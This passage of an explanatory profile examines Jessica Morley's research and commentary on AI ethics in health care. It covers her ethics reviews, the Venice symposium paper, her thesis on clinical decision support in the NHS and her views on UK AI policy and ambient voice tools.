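These numbers are weak evidence. The difference between the number of people who wanted design specifications and the number who had used them is about eight. The sample was self-selected, all the interviewees were in the UK, and the team found some of the start-up interviewees through Digital Catapult, which also funded Morley's work on the paper. Morley and colleagues called the research a pilot study and warned that some participants might have misunderstood the questions or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Like the larger NHSX survey, the study relied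 on self-reports.

The recommendations are more practical than those of the earlier papers. One interviewee said that ethics becomes a burden when it is "something else to do", so the authors suggested adding prompts to the software that teams already use to manage projects. This would make an ethics review as routine as having a colleague check the code. The authors also recommended compulsory ethics courses for computer science students and whistleblowing policies that outsiders could audit.

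Reviews can show which tools exist and surveys can show which ones people say they want, but neither can show whether a tool changes what developers build. To learn that, researchers would have to give the tool to some teams and not others and compare the systems they produced, or at least track design decisions before and after. Morley's team asked for evaluations of existing tools in 2019, and in 2021 they still described the effect of those tools as insufficiently tested. Other researchers have since taken up the phrase "from what to how" and added their own proposals. For example, *The 3D model of ethical AI practice* (Ball and Helliwell, 2025) offers questions for developers to address during design, development and deployment, though this model also needs to be tested.

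### Two reviews of AI ethics in health care

Morley's reviews of health care examine what can go wrong, whereas the 2019 grid covered what developers could do about it. She wrote the first review with six others, including Machado, Floridi, Taddeo and her NHSX colleague Indra Joshi. It circulated as a preprint titled *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, and a journal published the final version in 2020. The team searched five databases and ended up with 156 papers.

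They sorted the ethical concerns into three classes:

- Epistemic concerns are about weak evidence. The preprint's examples include a smartwatch that reports an irregular heartbeat because it can't read the wearer's pulse properly, and IBM's cancer software, Watson for Oncology, which did worse for Chinese patients because its training data were mostly Western.
- Normative concerns are about unfair or far-reaching effects. An algorithm that learns to put patients with better expected outcomes first may push people from ethnic minorities down the list.
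- Traceability concerns arise when nobody can find the cause of a harm or say who should answer for it.

The reviewers then looked at each class at six levels, from the individual patient up to society, which is useful because the same fault can do different kinds of damage. A doctor who misdiagnoses one patient may be corrected before seeing the next, but a faulty algorithm can repeat the mistake for thousands, turning an individual harm into a group one. If doctors rely on the software too much, they may lose skills, and patients may feel that nobody is listening to them. Health officials can also waste resources by trusting bad predictions. The preprint's example is Google Flu Trends, which misjudged the spread of influenza in the United States.

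Morley and Floridi updated the review in *The Ethics of AI in Health Care* (2024). They kept the three classes and the six levels but described the concerns more broadly. The normative class now includes the possibility that AI could change what health means and how doctors practise medicine. Traceability now covers the whole process of developing AI, which they say is opaque enough to undermine existing ways of holding people to account. According to the abstract, the update is meant to help policymakers, regulators and "other high-level stakeholders" decide what regulation should cover, whereas the 2020 review also addressed developers.

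The reviewers took their classes from a 2016 map of concerns about algorithms in general, which Mittelstadt had written with Floridi, Taddeo and others, and looked for medical examples of each. Because the classes didn't come from the health literature, the fact that they are unchanged doesn't show that the problems stayed the same. *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a scoping review of 227 papers by another team, instead sorted patient-related issues under the four traditional principles of medical ethics and found that these covered them all. That result raises the question of whether Floridi's fifth principle, explicability, needs to be separate.

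The first review left out patient safety, privacy and evidence that a product works, because these issues affect all digital health technology and the team wanted to isolate what was new about AI. That made sense for a map of the ethics literature, but it makes the review less useful to hospitals, which would want to start with the evidence when deciding whether to buy a product.

### The Venice paper

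*Global Health in the Age of AI*, the paper from the November 2024 symposium in Venice, puts much more emphasis on evidence. More than 40 specialists attended the symposium, and the paper's 25 authors include the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera and the Harvard lawyer Glenn Cohen. The journal *Minds and Machines* published it in September 2025, before the Fondazione Giorgio Cini published its book.

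The paper aims to explain why so little health AI reaches patients, citing an estimate that fewer than 2% of models get beyond the prototype stage. Part of its explanation is the state of AI ethics, and this part reads like an update to *From What to How*. There are now so many frameworks that developers struggle to choose one, and most still focus on principles at the expense of methods. Few say what to do when principles conflict, as when protecting privacy means collecting too little data about a minority to serve it well. Most also judge one product at a time and rely on Western ideas about individual autonomy that may not suit other countries.

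Ethics is only one of the obstacles. Many health systems have poor data, old computers or unreliable electricity. Regulators struggle with products that change after approval. Good trials are scarce, and trials often measure the wrong thing. In a review of 64 randomised trials of AI, the most common outcome was whether staff had used the system as its developers intended. Fewer than 10% reported outcomes closer to clinical usefulness.

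The paper sets out five requirements for a health system that wants to use AI well:

1. Clinical data should be accurate from the start, and developers should be able to use them without taking away supposedly anonymous copies. No single company should control much of the supply chain.
2. Clinicians should be able to check an AI system's output during a consultation and override it.
3. AI should serve the whole population and respect patients' choices, including the choice not to know something about their health.
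4. Regulators should test AI as rigorously as anything else in medicine, and the law should divide liability fairly among developers, health organisations and clinicians.
5. Developers and health systems should measure and reduce the energy that AI uses.

The first requirement closely follows the Goldacre Review's case for trusted research environments, though most of the co-authors come from outside the UK. Their range of countries and professions makes the paper more than a restatement of Morley's views on the NHS. However, it only summarizes what invited experts discussed over three days, and their agreement doesn't show that the measures would work.

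The paper describes the five requirements as necessary but not sufficient. The Fondazione Giorgio Cini edition divides them into 30 conditions with no stated order of priority, so a health ministry that could afford only three would have to decide for itself where to start. The paper also says that developers already face too much guidance, though its own conditions add to the amount.

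## The doctoral study of clinical AI in the NHS and her policy positions since

When the Venice group asked why so little AI reaches patients, Morley had already spent three years on a version of the same question. Her doctoral thesis asks what information infrastructure the NHS needs for algorithmic clinical decision support software (ACDSS) to succeed. This software analyses a patient's record and advises the clinician during care, for example by estimating the risk of a disease or suggesting a treatment. Morley counts staff, working routines, regulations and monitoring as infrastructure, as well as computers and data. She excludes consumer apps and software that only interprets images.

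In her thesis, Morley counts software as successful if it is technically feasible, socially acceptable, ethically justifiable and legally compliant. A program that predicts strokes accurately and breaks no law would still fail if patients refused to let it use their records. None of these criteria requires that patients end up healthier, but Morley later includes this among the things the infrastructure has to make possible.

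### What she read and whom she asked

Morley began with a realist review, a type of literature review that asks why a programme works, for whom and in what circumstances. Her first searches found 3,106 different articles. Screening the titles and abstracts left 1,117, but she could not get hold of 556 of them, almost exactly half. She read the rest and kept 135, then added 78 from later alerts and reference lists, for a total of 213. Half is a lot to miss, even though missing articles matter less in a review that looks for explanations than in one that adds up results.

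She then interviewed 73 people online over six weeks from October 2022, including eight clinicians, eight technologists, seven patients and seven policymakers. She recruited them through Twitter, LinkedIn and specialist NHS forums, so they probably cared about the subject more than most people. Interviews like these can show why a nurse distrusts a piece of software, but not how common that distrust is. Morley avoided quoting her interviewees directly, to protect their anonymity, so readers can't check her interpretation against their words.

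Finally, she analysed the promises and assumptions in 62 government documents published since May 2015. The documents are good evidence of what the government said it would do by mid-2023, but not of what hospitals were doing.

### Why the software fails in the NHS

Clinicians have used simpler decision support for decades, such as the British National Formulary, a reference guide to medicines. Doctors consult it when they choose, without giving it access to the patient's record. Experts write the advice and revise it through an open process.

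ACDSS is harder to fit in at almost every point. It needs live access to records, which a hospital may keep in several systems that cannot exchange data. Clinicians may then have to log in separately or type the data in by hand. Interviewees told Morley that there was no list of the software pop-ups in use across the NHS, and that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, kept no register. Staff at one hospital used a tool that identified patients who needed blood thinners, but only because a contract required them to use it. The nurses often did the calculation themselves and then entered the answer into the software.

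They had some reason for doubt. In one review that Morley cites, only 2.2% of studies evaluated patient outcomes. In another, covering more than 100 trials and over a million patients, decision support raised the average proportion of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8%. Morley calls the software in that review "[A]CDSS". The brackets suggest that the trials included older kinds of decision support, so the figure may not apply to the newer kind. Clinicians also didn't know who would be liable if they followed bad advice or overrode good advice, and no court had settled the matter.

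Morley diagnoses the NHS's problem as "disorganised complexity", the mathematician Warren Weaver's term for a system with so many erratic parts that nobody can predict what a change will do. She wants common standards and clear responsibilities, which would make the parts of the NHS affect each other more predictably without making the whole system simple. Some of the contrast with the older software may be due to its age, since she notes that clinicians were sceptical of that software too in the early 1990s.

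### Three harmful scenarios

Morley then describes three scenarios for what could happen if the NHS installed the software without fixing these problems. She built them from her interviews, existing theory and the promises in the NHS Constitution.

In the first, the patient is no longer at the centre of care. Clinicians trust the record over the patient's own account of how she feels. Constant prediction makes staying well a full-time duty, and people who can't follow the advice are blamed. Patients also lose the right not to know about a future illness they can do nothing about.

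In the second scenario, losses of skill, attention and accountability, which her 2020 review had warned about, destroy the trust between patients and clinicians.

In the third, the NHS stops serving everyone equally. Morley imagines an ethnic group that lives in a polluted area and has a high rate of lung cancer. If the records include ethnicity but not pollution, the software may treat ethnicity as the predictor. Members of the group may then get useless advice on prevention and be blamed if they fall ill.

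She doesn't estimate how likely these scenarios are. The third has the firmest basis, because the gaps in the data already exist. The first depends more on people someday monitoring themselves all day and sharing the results.

Morley wants the NHS to watch for harm as clinical AI develops and keep the ability to change course. She rejects a pause until the risks are better understood, because much of the uncertainty comes from how the software and the health service would change each other. Waiting wouldn't remove that uncertainty, and patients would lose the benefits in the meantime.

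### One requirement, from flaw to remedy

Data quality is one example of how Morley gets from a problem to a recommendation. NHS staff record data to run the service, not to train algorithms. What a GP enters can depend on the order of the codes in a drop-down menu, or on whether the practice is paid for recording a condition. A model trained on these records may therefore learn patterns caused by menus and payments as well as by disease.

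The matching requirement is consistently good data, meaning data that are complete, up to date, free of duplicates, in a standard format and suitable for the task. Morley found little in policy that would produce such data. A cross-government framework told projects to "commit to data quality" but didn't explain what that involved.

Her remedy begins with standardising the forms that clinicians fill in. The NHS would do this with clinicians' help, so that the forms vary between medical specialties but not between software suppliers. Good data would then be a by-product of ordinary work. NHS staff would also prepare datasets for developers and disclose their gaps and any corrections. The NHS would use only software trained and validated on these datasets. That rule could exclude a well-tested foreign product, even though checking it against NHS data might be enough.

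### Why policy falls short

Morley scored how far government policy differed from her requirements in six areas, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 10 (complete difference).

| Area | What the NHS needs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Good data, and outputs that clinicians can interpret | 6 |
| Technology | Private, secure data access and systems that work together | 6 |
| Process | Thorough testing before and after the software enters use | 8 |
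| Objectives and values | Protection for universal, patient-centred, good-quality care | 9 |
| Staff and knowledge | Skilled analysts, informed leaders and confident clinicians | 3 |
| Management | Clear rules on data, devices, liability and audit | 7 |

The scores average 6.5, but they are her own judgements, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers. The ranking is plausible because governments have long experience of training staff and much less of protecting values in software.

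She argues that the gap exists because policy reflects the assumptions of technology companies, while her requirements reflect those of clinicians and academics. In her account, the companies assume that AI will deliver its benefits once the NHS buys it, that more information leads people to better decisions, and that regulation slows innovation. She asked interviewees what success would look like. Clinicians and researchers wanted complete records and warnings about prescribing errors. Technologists wanted continuous risk screening, and one hoped the NHS would become a national wellness service. The policymakers' answers were closer to the technologists'.

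This shows that the two groups agree but is weaker evidence that one influenced the other. Ministers may have listened to companies that already shared their views. The comparison also favours Morley's side, because she drew her ideal requirements largely from academic literature and then measured policy against them. She concedes there is no proof that her requirements are the only right ones.

### Four concepts for a better design

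To bring the two sides together, Morley proposes a shared purpose. The infrastructure should improve the utility, usability, efficacy and trustworthiness of the information the NHS already has, and it should do so for specific needs. An information need has a clear purpose, and there is evidence that the information will help to achieve it. Anything else is only a want. She links each concept to one of her four terms for success:

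- Usability supports technical feasibility. The software should work inside the patient record system, without extra logins or typing.
- Utility supports social acceptability. Clinicians should decide which problems need software, and the software should explain its advice.
- Trustworthiness supports ethical justifiability. Patients should help to choose the needs, and their own reports of how they are doing should count as much as measurements.
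- Efficacy supports legal compliance. Developers should have to prove that the software works, and regulators should treat it as a medical device.

The pairings are loose, since unproven software is as much an ethical problem as a legal one. The distinction between needs and wants is more practical. Morley applied it to the Federated Data Platform, which NHS England was then buying to connect data from many NHS organisations. One of its stated uses was "population health management", which she thought could mean almost anything. The contract's value had also risen from £240 million to £480 million without a clear explanation. She concluded that the platform served a want rather than a need. Much of her evidence came from a report by Foxglove and the Doctors' Association UK, which both campaigned on the issue.

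Morley describes her requirements as necessary but not sufficient. She had not piloted the model or revised it after an independent evaluation, and she acknowledges that her own experience may have influenced it too much. She also leaves open whether the software would ease the NHS's shortages or take money from something more useful.

### Growth and safety in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

At Yale, Morley has repeated many of these arguments as a commentator. In January 2025, a day after the UK government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, she criticised it on the podcast from Global Perspectives on Digital Health. She thought the debate on AI ethics had gone backwards. A few years earlier, governments and companies had presented ethics as a competitive advantage, whereas the plan focused on economic growth and building AI in the UK. She asked why it put the government on the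 side of innovators rather than society.

Morley's most specific objection was to the priority the plan gave to collecting the most valuable datasets. She thought it made no sense to value data before deciding what to do with them, and she would have started with the people missing from existing records. Much of the rest of her criticism was about the plan's language, which she thinks matters because companies and researchers echo it when they pitch for public money. But she also said the real test was what the government did, which nobody could know one day after the plan was published.

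She also complained that policymakers now talked about safety instead of ethics. She called safety a "tick box metricized thing" that was easy to achieve and budget for, and said it had nothing to do with the wider effects of AI on society.

Morley is right that safety tests can miss a lot. A system could pass all of them and still widen the gap between rich and poor patients. But safety researchers could reply that good testers go beyond a checklist and try to make a system fail in ways its developers didn't expect, and that what they find may be expensive to fix. Morley partly supports this view in her thesis, where she calls testing and monitoring vital safety criteria that the law should require, and criticises the government for leaving them to light-touch guidance. Her remark is more convincing as a complaint about ministers who want a simple number than as a description of safety research.

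### Consent and the minimum viable ethical product

Her main example of why obeying the law isn't enough is care.data, a 2013 plan to pool patients' electronic records and open them to innovators. Morley considers the scheme entirely legal, but the public objected and the government paused it. She says it lacked a social licence, meaning people had not accepted this use of their records. The GP data collection of 2021 met the same reaction; in her thesis's terms, both schemes were legally compliant but not socially acceptable. In 2025, she heard the same conversation starting again around a proposed National Data Library.

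In a June 2025 interview with Digital Health News, Morley called the choice between the public good and patient privacy a "complete myth", because technology had largely solved the problem. But secure systems don't give patients a say in what their records are used for, and care.data failed because the public didn't accept it.

The podcast's proposal for companies is a "minimum viable ethical product", a phrase adapted from the software term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. A company would build a basic level of ethics into its normal work and improve on it later. Morley argues that checking whether a product works equally well for different groups is already good engineering and lets the company sell to more people. This partly answers the developers in her earlier survey who worried about cost. It helps less when the ethical choice loses sales, and somebody still has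 to decide what the minimum is.

People often ask Morley whether a poor algorithm is better than no care at all, and she said she couldn't answer that in general. She wanted health services to be honest about the trade-off, because automated triage could leave the people with the greatest need dealing with an algorithm while others see a human.

### Personalisation and ambient voice technology

Morley also told Digital Health News that the NHS was too interested in "hyper-personalisation", by which she meant using AI to tailor care and advice to each individual. In her view, this shifts responsibility for health from the state to the patient. Advice to avoid polluted air is of little use to someone who can't afford to move, and Morley said that giving people information without changing their surroundings was essentially "victim blaming". She wanted the NHS to use AI to study how social and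 environmental conditions affect the health of whole populations.

Morley raised the same worry in her thesis, but she also presented personalised advice as one of the main attractions of clinical AI. By 2025 she was placing more emphasis on populations. A health service could pursue both. She expected little to change until someone made a compelling economic case that individual care alone would not deliver the efficiency the government wanted.

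Her view of ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical record, seems to have become more cautious. In January 2025 she suggested that the technology might help poorer countries benefit from AI without first investing heavily in electronic records. In June she called uncontrolled use of it "very dangerous". In May 2026 she was still advising resident doctors to embrace AI but steer it.

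Morley is concerned that the software interprets what it hears as well as transcribing it. She described cases in which it recorded that a patient had already had a test that the patient still needed. The test then never happens, and the patient may get a late or wrong diagnosis. She gave no figures for how often this occurs. She was also a member of the National Data Guardian's panel.

She argued that most of these products should count as medical devices but that the system didn't yet recognise them as such. According to her thesis, the MHRA had promised in 2022 to widen its rules to cover software that turns input data into output data, which would seem to include a program that turns speech into a medical record. But she also found that the agency had no plans for AI-specific requirements and didn't intend to regulate how developers of clinical decision software produced evidence that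 it worked. If it took the same approach to ambient voice products, classifying them as medical devices would not be enough to get the proof she wants.
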